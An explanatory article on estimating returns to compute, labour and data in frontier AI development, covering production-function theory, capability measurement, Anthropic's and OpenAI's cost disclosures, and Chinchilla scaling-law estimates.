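# Estimating the returns to compute, data and labour in frontier AI development

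## What a production function says about building AI models

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They buy computing power ("compute"), data, and the labour of researchers and engineers, and use these to build models and turn them into paid services. In economics, the returns to an input are the extra output a producer gets by buying more of it. The returns to compute, data and labour help determine how a developer should divide its budget, and how fast AI would advance if one input ran short while another became cheap.

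The standard tool for such questions is the production function, a rule that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Estimating one is hard even for a steelworks, and harder for an AI developer, because AI companies publish little about their inputs and there is no agreed unit for their output.

### Elasticities, scale and the last dollar

Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas published the best-known production function in 1928:

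Y = A·K^a·L^b

Y is output, K is capital (compute, in AI applications), L is labour, and A is productivity, which covers everything else that raises output from the same inputs. The exponents a and b are output elasticities, each giving the percentage rise in output when its input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, set a at 0.2 for compute and b at 0.8 for researchers, and found a reasonable fit to five decades of AI papers, patents and benchmark results.

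A hypothetical lab with those exponents, A equal to 1, 30 units of compute and 30 researchers produces 30 units of output. Doubling only its compute raises output to 34.5, while doubling only its researchers raises output to 52.2. Doubling both raises output to exactly 60.

That last figure illustrates returns to scale, which is how output responds when all inputs rise in the same proportion. In a Cobb-Douglas function, returns to scale are measured by the sum of the elasticities. Here the sum is 1, so returns are constant. A sum above 1 would mean increasing returns, and a sum below 1 would mean decreasing returns. With exponents of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, doubling every input would multiply output by only 1.74. Economists often estimate this sum for ordinary firms. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024) reports it for British companies, which report their output in pounds,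 and finds that it rose between 1997 and 2021.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. In the toy lab, one more researcher adds about 0.8 and one more unit of compute about 0.2. Once the lab has 60 units of compute, the next unit adds only 0.11, although the elasticity is still 0.2. People often call this fall in marginal product "diminishing returns". It happens with any constant elasticity below 1, even when returns to scale are constant or increasing.

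Marginal products also determine how best to spend a fixed budget. The last dollar spent on each input should add the same output. The toy lab meets this condition if a unit of compute costs $1 and a researcher costs $4, because a researcher adds four times as much output as a unit of compute. The lab spends $30 on compute and $120 on researchers, so compute's share of total spending (its cost share) is 20%, which equals its elasticity. With constant returns, cost shares always equal elasticities at the cheapest mix. Douglas and Verstyuk used this equality to infer an elasticity from spending. Payroll takes about 80% of value added in US research and development organisations, so they set the labour elasticity at 0.8. This inference is reliable only if managers have already found the cheapest mix.

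*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the slope of output against an input on logarithmic axes, at a given point. That slope can change from point to point, but a Cobb-Douglas function makes it the same everywhere, a convenient assumption that may well be false.

### How easily one input replaces another

Cobb-Douglas also fixes in advance how readily a producer can swap inputs. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function leaves that open:

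Y = A·(γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. The new parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of inputs when their relative prices change by 1%. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The formula becomes Cobb-Douglas when σ equals 1. It approaches fixed proportions as σ approaches 0, as in a recipe where extra flour is useless without extra eggs.

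The table shows the toy lab under four values of σ, with a weight of 0.2 on compute. The second column shows how a cost-minimising lab responds when wages double relative to the price of compute. In the other columns, the lab adds researchers while compute stays at 30 units.

| σ | Change in compute per researcher when relative wages double | Output with 300 researchers | Output with 3,000 researchers |
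|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ×4 | 224 | 2,017 |
| 1 | ×2 | 189 | 1,194 |
| 0.5 | ×1.4 | 107 | 144 |
| near 0 | none | 30 | 30 |

At σ = 0.5, output cannot exceed 150, however many researchers are added. This ceiling is why σ matters so much to people who expect AI systems to do research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the CES form to work out whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stall the work of a very large number of automated researchers.

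Returns to scale are separate from how easily one input can replace another. *Deriving Production Functions in Economics Through Data-Driven Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses a version of the CES function with an additional exponent, v, for returns to scale. If v = 2 and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, doubling both compute and researchers quadruples output, but adding researchers without adding compute can raise output only up to a limit.

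### Training, research and deployment

"Returns to compute" can refer to any of three production functions, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

Training turns compute and data into capability. Compute here means the computation used in the final training run, which produces the released model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The data are mostly text, counted in tokens, or word fragments. Researchers contribute by improving algorithms, so their labour is not a separate input here. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 for matching GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Controlled experiments often measure the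 result by the model's prediction error, which has its own formula and exponents.

Research produces those better algorithms. Its inputs are researchers, experimental compute (compute for research runs whose weights the developer does not release) and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the work. Economists often combine them into one index, research effort. The output is a speed: how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. Whitfill and Wu write it as

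rate of improvement in A = θ·A^φ·F^λ

where A now stands for algorithmic efficiency, F is a CES combination of research compute and labour, and θ sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, people working in parallel partly duplicate one another. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the one before. With φ = 0 and λ = 1, for example, a lab whose algorithms have become twice as efficient needs twice the effort to keep improving them by the same percentage each year. So a large elasticity of training output to compute implies nothing about whether research is getting harder.

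Deployment uses chips, energy and a trained model to produce answers that customers pay for. The compute that runs models after training is called inference compute. (Developers also use it for their own research, where it counts as a research input.) *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy use of language models, defines output as tokens of a fixed quality at a fixed speed of service. The number of tokens per second is the lower of two limits, scaled down for idle capacity. One limit is usable compute divided by compute per token, and the other is delivered power divided by energy per token. The paper cites about 3.5 joules per token for a model with some 65 billion parameters, and about 1.2 joules when engineers store the model's numbers at lower precision. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the gap is rough. At these rates, one megawatt at the chips supports at most 286,000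 or 833,000 tokens a second. If the chips can produce only 200,000, more electricity would not increase output.

That is the fixed-proportions case, σ near 0. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses a CES function for deployment, with computing capital, tokens and human labour as inputs and the value of the final response as output. Treating tokens as an input rather than the output allows for a substitution that *Position* sets aside, since a small model that works through a problem at length can sometimes match a large one that answers at once. Both descriptions can hold, because a data centre cannot replace electricity with chips at short notice, but a customer who wants a correct answer may have several ways to buy it.

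The same chip can be used for research, training or deployment. Research improves training, training produces the models that are deployed, and deployed models now assist research. An elasticity is therefore almost impossible to interpret unless the reader knows which production function it comes from.

### Capability has no natural unit

The output of deployment can be counted in tokens or dollars, and algorithmic efficiency can be measured by the compute it saves. Capability has no comparable unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, illustrates this with school marks. Scoring six out of ten when another pupil scores four does not make someone 50% better at maths.

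The most common measure in this literature is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, rising with the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The predicted scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty were doubled and the steepness of every curve halved, or if the same constant were added to every capability and difficulty. Economists would say the scale lacks identification, meaning that the data could not, even in principle, distinguish the true parameter values from others. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by convention, fixing it to one benchmark.

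Epoch AI then rescales the result so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale, but 46% higher on the raw scale, where Ho and colleagues put the two models at 2.65 and 1.81. An elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes, so its value also depends on this arbitrary choice of scale.

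In the Cobb-Douglas version of the toy lab, with 30 units of compute and 30 researchers, suppose three observers record the same output on different scales. One records Y, another records Y squared, and the third records e^Y.

| Recorded output | Compute elasticity | Labour elasticity | Returns to scale | Compute needed to replace one researcher | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 units | 1 |
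| Y² | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 units | 1 |
| e^Y | 6 | 24 | 30 | 4 units | 1 |

The observers are looking at the same lab, but their estimates of the elasticity of compute differ thirtyfold, and they disagree about whether returns to scale are constant or steeply increasing. They agree about σ and about the rate at which a small amount of one input can replace another. Relabelling output is like renumbering the contour lines on a map. Points at equal height remain at equal height, and substitution depends only on the shape of the lines.

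Real estimates of the elasticity also depend on how capability is defined. Ho and colleagues find that capability rises by about 0.168 raw units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, averaged over three families of Meta's Llama models. If capability is defined as the exponential of the raw score, the elasticity is 0.168. They also give a formula for converting raw scores into time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate). If capability is defined as the time horizon, the elasticity is 0.62, and if it is defined as the exponential of the ECI, the elasticity is roughly 4.

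Cunningham and colleagues use that last definition and estimate 6.5 from a regression across released models, which is more than thirty times the 0.2 of Douglas and Verstyuk. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the size of the estimate depends on how capability is defined, as Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote. If they had defined it as the exponential of 0.03 times the ECI, the same regression would have given about 0.2. The two figures would not be comparable even in matching units, since 6.5 describes training, while 0.2 describes research and comes from payroll shares.

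The dependence on units also weakens an argument that Douglas and Verstyuk make for their model. They count it as evidence of validity that their value of 0.2 is close to the exponents of 0.05 to 0.15 found in training experiments. But squaring the performance measure would double the experimental exponents without changing the payroll share, so the closeness is partly a result of how people happen to score models.

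Economists who study child development met this difficulty earlier, because children's skills have no natural scale either. Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, showed that under the usual restrictions on a CES function, recording one skill measure in months instead of years can change the estimated effect of parental investment, and even which investment plan looks best. He recommends reporting only quantities that do not depend on the units. In the AI case, the product of elasticities along a chain can be such a quantity. If Cunningham and colleagues divided the ECI by ten before taking the exponential, the elasticity of capability to compute would fall from 6.5 to 0.65, the elasticity of research effort to capability would rise tenfold, and their product would not change.

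Even σ, which doesn't change when the output is relabelled, can change when the inputs are. If each input to a CES function with σ = 2 is recorded as its square root, the inputs look like perfect substitutes. Chip-hours and headcounts have natural units, so there is little reason to transform them this way. "Data quality" and "AI capability" do not, and *Early Investment Snowballs for Low-Skill Children* (2026) notes that with inputs of that kind the substitution parameter has no value independent of scale. Replacing an input with a different concept can change the estimate even more. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when they measure research compute directly, and at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead count the near-frontier experiments that the compute could support.

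The spending rule compares what two inputs add to the same output, so a developer can use it to decide whether to move a dollar from chips to researchers without choosing a unit of capability. To decide whether to spend an additional dollar at all, the developer needs a price for the capability it would buy.

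## Company accounts and cost estimates: how much compute, labour and data developers use

To estimate what a developer gets from an input, an economist first has to know how much of it the developer used. For years outsiders estimated this from press leaks, chip specifications and the power ratings of data centres. They can now also use the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 so that it could sell shares to the public. Compute spending is now fairly clear, at least for this one company, but labour and data remain much harder to observe.

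### Counting compute in operations, chips and dollars

The physical unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the count should include only the parameters in use.

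Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can start from the other end:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the usual number format for training. With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the hypothetical run takes about 17 days. At 30% utilisation, the same 17 days would yield a quarter less computation, and an outsider who assumed 40% would not know that their estimate was too high.

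The dollar cost of this run also depends on whether the chips are priced as rented or owned. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $8.3 million. If the developer instead owns the chips, and each one cost $40,000 with its share of servers and networking and lasts four years, the purchase price works out to $1.14 per chip-hour, or $4.8 million for the run, before electricity and maintenance. Both are reasonable costs for the same computation. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, so a comparison of the four can easily mix the two methods.

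Prices also change, so a developer's spending can grow faster or slower than its stock of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the rental price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, although AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

Epoch AI estimates a whole company's computing power from the electrical capacity of its data centres. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses chip specifications and an assumed mix of chips to convert these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each with the peak speed of one H100 chip. Electrical capacity roughly tripled each year, while computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because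 newer chips perform more computation per watt.

OpenAI's cloud spending, which press reports put at $16 billion in 2025, provides a check on this estimate. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew at a steady rate through the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI spent about $2 per H100-equivalent-hour. That is a plausible rental price, so the chip estimate and the reported spending roughly agree. Both exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%.

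The methods agree less well for Anthropic. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, over 70% of OpenAI's. But its compute spending for the year was only about 46% of OpenAI's reported $16 billion. A rival's memo is weak evidence, but the two figures could both be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year, because its annual spending would then understate its year-end capacity. Compute use is even harder to estimate for Google and Meta. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind gets slightly under half of the total.

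### What Anthropic's accounts separate

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

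These figures can be used to check the leaks that earlier research relied on. Press reports put compute spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, which add up to almost exactly the published figure. Estimates of total costs were less accurate. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to projected revenue of $4.5 billion. The revenue projection was close, but the true total was 30% higher. Part of the gap may come from how the loss was defined, because the projection used EBITDA, a profit measure that excludes depreciation and, in many companies' versions, stock compensation.

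Anthropic's accounts break down costs by purpose and give a total for compute, but they do not break down compute by purpose. Estimating a production function requires that breakdown, with separate figures for research compute, customer compute and so on. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as running compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

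The published totals limit how the compute bill could be split between serving users and other work. The cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that was compute, serving those customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most another $640 million, presumably recorded under sales and marketing. If that is right, at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the bill, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

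Total operating costs were $16.98 billion, the sum of revenue and the operating loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Most of the remaining cells were calculated by subtraction.

| Purpose, first half of 2026 ($ billion) | Compute | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | at most 2.4 | 0 or more | 2.4 |
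| Sales, marketing, partner fees and free access | at most 0.6 | at least 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Research, development and administration | at least 5.9 | at most 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Total | 8.9 | 8.0 | 17.0 |

The row for research, development and administration matters most for the research production function. Compute makes up at least 52% of it. Researchers' pay, their shares, purchased data and all of the company's administration have to fit into the other 48%. Labour's share at Anthropic is therefore far below the 80% payroll share that Douglas and Verstyuk used. (Whether Anthropic's mix is the cheapest one is a separate matter.)

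A year earlier, serving customers had taken up to 44% of compute, and research and internal use had taken at least half. Spending on research compute then grew about fivefold, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold and revenue grew 14-fold. Cheaper serving explains part of this. But Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so the serving share also partly reflects how the company chose to ration its chips.

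### The third quarter and the price of urgency

Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November. Its compute and infrastructure cost $18.808 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, 77% more than the roughly $5.6 billion implied for the second.

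The amount of computation grew by less than this. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not publish the premium. If it were 50%, the quarter's $9.86 billion would have bought compute worth $8.2 billion at multi-year contract prices, and measuring compute in dollars would overstate the quantity by 20%.

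Revenue per dollar of compute moved for the same reason, climbing from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then falling to about $1.72 in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, links the company's return to an operating loss that quarter with both slower growth and higher costs. The ratio does not measure the return to compute, because Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. For most of this period, it was paying for compute based on old forecasts of demand while earning revenue from current demand.

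Items unrelated to production can distort the cost shares too. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Compute was 56% of operating costs with those charges and 64% without them. The net loss is even less useful for estimating cost shares. Of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in nine months, $94.3 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments, whose recorded cost to the company rose with its valuation.

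Headline figures for Anthropic's contracts measure commitments to future spending. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after the end of September, roughly three times the company's compute bill for the previous twelve. The rest is spread over many years, and Anthropic can leave some contracts early. For example, it can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Commitments are evidence of what a developer expects compute to be worth, but they should not enter a production function as compute used.

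### OpenAI's accounts, and how little goes to the final run

OpenAI's figures are less official. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, summarises an audited statement for 2025 that became public through the writer Ed Zitron and was verified by the *Financial Times*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The reported $16 billion for cloud compute is about 47% of those costs, compared with 58% at Anthropic in the same year. The newsletter also reports that close to half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft. This fits the $16 billion only loosely, because Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as being its largest compute supplier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before.

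Neither company publishes how much of its R&D compute goes to the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, most of it on research and experiments and only about 10%, or half a billion dollars, on the final training runs of released models. The estimate combines reported spending with inferred sizes for individual runs. Even if it were off by a good deal, final runs would still be a small share of the total.

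Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed more when they listed their shares. Denain and Wu (2026) use those disclosures to support the conclusion in their title, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They note that before a final run, developers run experiments at various scales, test which ideas work, generate synthetic data, and train models that they never release. The disclosures show that the pattern does not depend on OpenAI's unusual size or on a single set of leaks.

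A study that measures inputs by the FLOP of released models misses nine tenths of research compute if final runs take only a tenth. This matters little for estimating how training compute turns into capability, since only the final run trains the model in question, but it seriously distorts estimates of how research improves algorithms. Multiplying the final run's compute by a fixed factor corrects for the omission only if the final run's share of research compute stays constant, and there is no reason to expect it to. For example, a developer that trains one enormous model in a year and spends the next on small experiments will have a very different share in each.

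### Labour: people, pay and shares

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Headcount at frontier developers has commonly grown two- to threefold a year. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose 4.8-fold over the same period, so its compute spending per employee rose from roughly $1.0 million a quarter to $1.9 million.

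Headcount is easy to obtain but is a poor measure of research labour. It gives a salesperson the same weight as the inventor of a new training method, and research staff may not grow at the same rate as the company. A year-end count also overstates the labour available during a year in which the workforce nearly tripled. A company that grows at a constant percentage rate from 1,960 people to 5,300 over a year employs about 3,360 on average, well below the year-end count.

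Economists often measure labour by pay instead, on the theory that employers pay more for workers who produce more. In AI, this measure depends heavily on whether pay includes stock compensation, and few other choices in this literature change an estimated cost share so much. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's salaries came to about $700 million in 2024 and its stock compensation to $4.4 billion. On these numbers, labour was about 12% of the combined cost of labour and R&D compute if one counts only salaries, and about half if one also counts stock.

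Companies normally value a share grant at the share price on the day they make it and spread the cost over the years in which the employee earns it. The accounts may therefore show a low cost for an engineer who joined when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value, although keeping that engineer now depends on the current price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected range of $70 to $78 a share.

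Anthropic's published profit figures imply an upper limit on its stock compensation. For the first nine months of 2026, it reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $4.08 billion, which excludes stock compensation and other items. The excluded items total $5.34 billion, so stock compensation should be no higher than that. If they include the $2.0 billion for donations, the limit falls to about $3.3 billion.

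Anthropic spent at most $5.3 billion on all labour in the first half of 2026, or 31% of its total costs. Its costs other than compute were $8.0 billion, and at least $2.7 billion of this went on fees to partners, chiefly the cloud companies that resell Claude. The rest covered salaries, shares, data, offices and everything else. Before the filing, Epoch AI could isolate staff costs at MiniMax and Z.ai but not at Anthropic.

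*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Comparing this range with the 31% does not show that labour's share has held steady or fallen since, because the two figures measure different things. The range covers the cost of developing particular models, whereas the 31% is a ceiling that includes non-labour costs and is calculated for a whole company that also serves thousands of business customers.

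The remaining difficulty is measuring the quality of labour, which the use of Claude has made harder. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Multiplying the headcount by 45 would be a poor adjustment for quality, because code is only one part of research and an AI system can produce a lot of it without a matching gain in results. Revenue per employee, which rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, is no better as a measure of quality, because it rises whenever the company rents more chips or finds more customers.

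When Claude does work that an engineer would have done, the cost appears under compute because the company is paying for chips. A falling payroll share could therefore mean that researchers have become less important, or that they now direct a large amount of work that is recorded as compute. To treat AI research labour as a separate input, an economist would need to know how much compute Anthropic uses to run Claude internally, which the company does not disclose.

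### Data: many purchases and hardly any accounts

Developers collect public text, license archives from publishers, pay annotators to label or rank answers, and hire experts such as doctors and programmers to write difficult problems with solutions. They also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or software tasks in which a model practises and a program scores the result. Developers rarely list data spending separately in their accounts. For Anthropic, the $5.3 billion upper bound for the first half of 2026 covers both purchased data and all staff pay, so it only loosely limits estimates of data spending.

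The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the following year. $1 billion would be about 5% of the company's compute bill for roughly the same period. Anthropic may not have spent that much, however, and the figure excludes every other kind of data.

In the same month, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This is one of the largest known payments connected with training data, but it is a poor guide to what another book would add to a model, because it compensates for past copying and the threat of much higher damages in court influenced the price.

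Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint says these customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. An unknown part of it is spending on training data, although it may well look like an ordinary software subscription in the buyers' accounts.

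Data spending also leaves out synthetic data. When a developer's own models write the training examples, the cost is chip time, so Denain and Wu count it as R&D compute. A developer that stops paying contractors and generates its examples instead will appear to have cut data and raised compute, even if it trains on the same number of examples. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much data a model received. Token counts are a better physical measure, but they treat a token from a web forum the same as one from a carefully checked proof.

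### The best available measures

The table gives the most useful measure of each input and the error most likely to mislead someone who uses that measure in a production function. The labour and data entries are much weaker than the others.

| Input | Best available measure | Latest value | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, in dollars | Compute and infrastructure expense | Anthropic: $18.8 billion, January to September 2026 | Price changes, especially costly short-term rental |
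| Compute, in chips | H100-equivalents, from power capacity | OpenAI: about 1.7 million, end of 2025 | Assumed chip mix; omits chips that partners run |
| Research and internal compute | Compute bill minus the most that serving could have cost | Anthropic: at least 66% of compute, first half of 2026 | Mixes training, experiments and staff use of Claude |
| Final training runs | Share of R&D compute | OpenAI: about 10%, 2024 | Inferred from leaks; may vary from year to year |
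| Labour, in people | Headcount | Anthropic: about 5,300, September 2026 | Includes non-researchers; omits work done by AI |
| Labour, in dollars | Costs left after compute and partner fees | Anthropic: at most $5.3 billion, first half of 2026 | Includes data, offices and other costs |
| Data | Individual deals and press reports | More than $1 billion a year under discussion at Anthropic for environments, 2025 | No complete total; synthetic data count as compute |

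Adding up such figures across developers would show how much a country spends on AI, but not how much AI it produces. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate national AI production, adjusted for quality. The adjustment matters because the price of a given result falls quickly. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who spent the same amount as before could buy about 1.67 times as many tasks, but Anthropic's revenue from that customer would not change.

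## Controlled training experiments: returns to model size and training tokens

In controlled training experiments, researchers train many models that differ only in size and in the amount of text they learn from, then measure how well each one predicts new text. Because the researchers set the inputs themselves, a large model's result can't be due to a better team or a luckier year. Company accounts can't rule out such explanations, because managers buy more inputs when they expect good results. The curve fitted to the experimental results is called a scaling law, and in economic terms it is an estimated production function for the final training run.

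### The Chinchilla formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known of these experiments in 2022. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways. One analysis followed models of a fixed size as they saw more tokens. Another fixed the compute budget and looked for the model size that gave the lowest error. The last fitted a single formula to all the runs:

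L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2 means a typical probability of about 13.5%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens, since text can't be predicted perfectly. A and B set the size of the added loss from having a finite model and finite data, and α and β set how quickly that added loss shrinks as N and D grow. The sum of these two added losses is the reducible loss.

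In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants from the 2022 data and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These values give a loss of 1.974 for a model with 73 billion parameters trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. The reducible loss is 0.157, of which 0.080 comes from limited size and 0.076 from limited data.

### From two inputs to one compute budget

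Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget C, a developer who wants 1% more parameters must give up about 1% of the tokens. The extra parameters lower the size penalty by α% and the lost tokens raise the data penalty by β%. At the best mix, these two changes cancel:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

This is the rule about the last dollar again, since a 1% increase in either input costs the same. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

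N^(α+β) = (α·A)/(β·B) · (C/6)^β

The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). The first condition also makes the data penalty α/β times the size penalty, so

reducible loss = (1 + α/β) · A/N^α

Putting the growth of N into this expression shows that the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, the exponent is 0.1295/0.72, or about 0.18. Ten times the compute multiplies reducible loss by 10^(−0.18), or 0.66, removing about a third of it. The table compares this estimate with the original 2022 estimate and with estimates for three newer model families by Merrill and colleagues (2026), as cited in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026).

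| Estimate | α | β | Compute exponent | Reducible loss removed by 10× compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 30% | about 90× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same data | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 34% | about 50× |
| Merrill and colleagues, family 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 23% | about 430× |
| Merrill and colleagues, family 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 23% | about 480× |
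| Merrill and colleagues, family 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 21% | about 960× |

The last column shows how much a small difference in an exponent matters over a long range, not that the 2026 models are worse. A training method with a lower exponent can still give a lower loss at every practical budget if its A, B and E are smaller, and losses measured on different text aren't directly comparable.

Even on the refitted estimate, ten times the compute reduces the example model's total loss by less than 3%, from 1.974 to 1.921. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, with a ceiling of 16.2%. The elasticity of quality with respect to compute is 0.18 if quality is defined as one divided by reducible loss, but 0.014 at this point if it is defined as one divided by total loss.

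On the first definition, the elasticity at the best mix is 0.18 each for parameters and tokens, so returns to scale are 0.36. Doubling both inputs takes four times the compute and raises quality by 28%.

### Why the refit changed the answer

Hoffmann and colleagues' first two analyses implied a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which they used for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed DeepMind's larger Gopher. Their fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, and this discrepancy looked like evidence that the formula had the wrong shape.

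Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. Fitting the same formula to these points gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two analyses.

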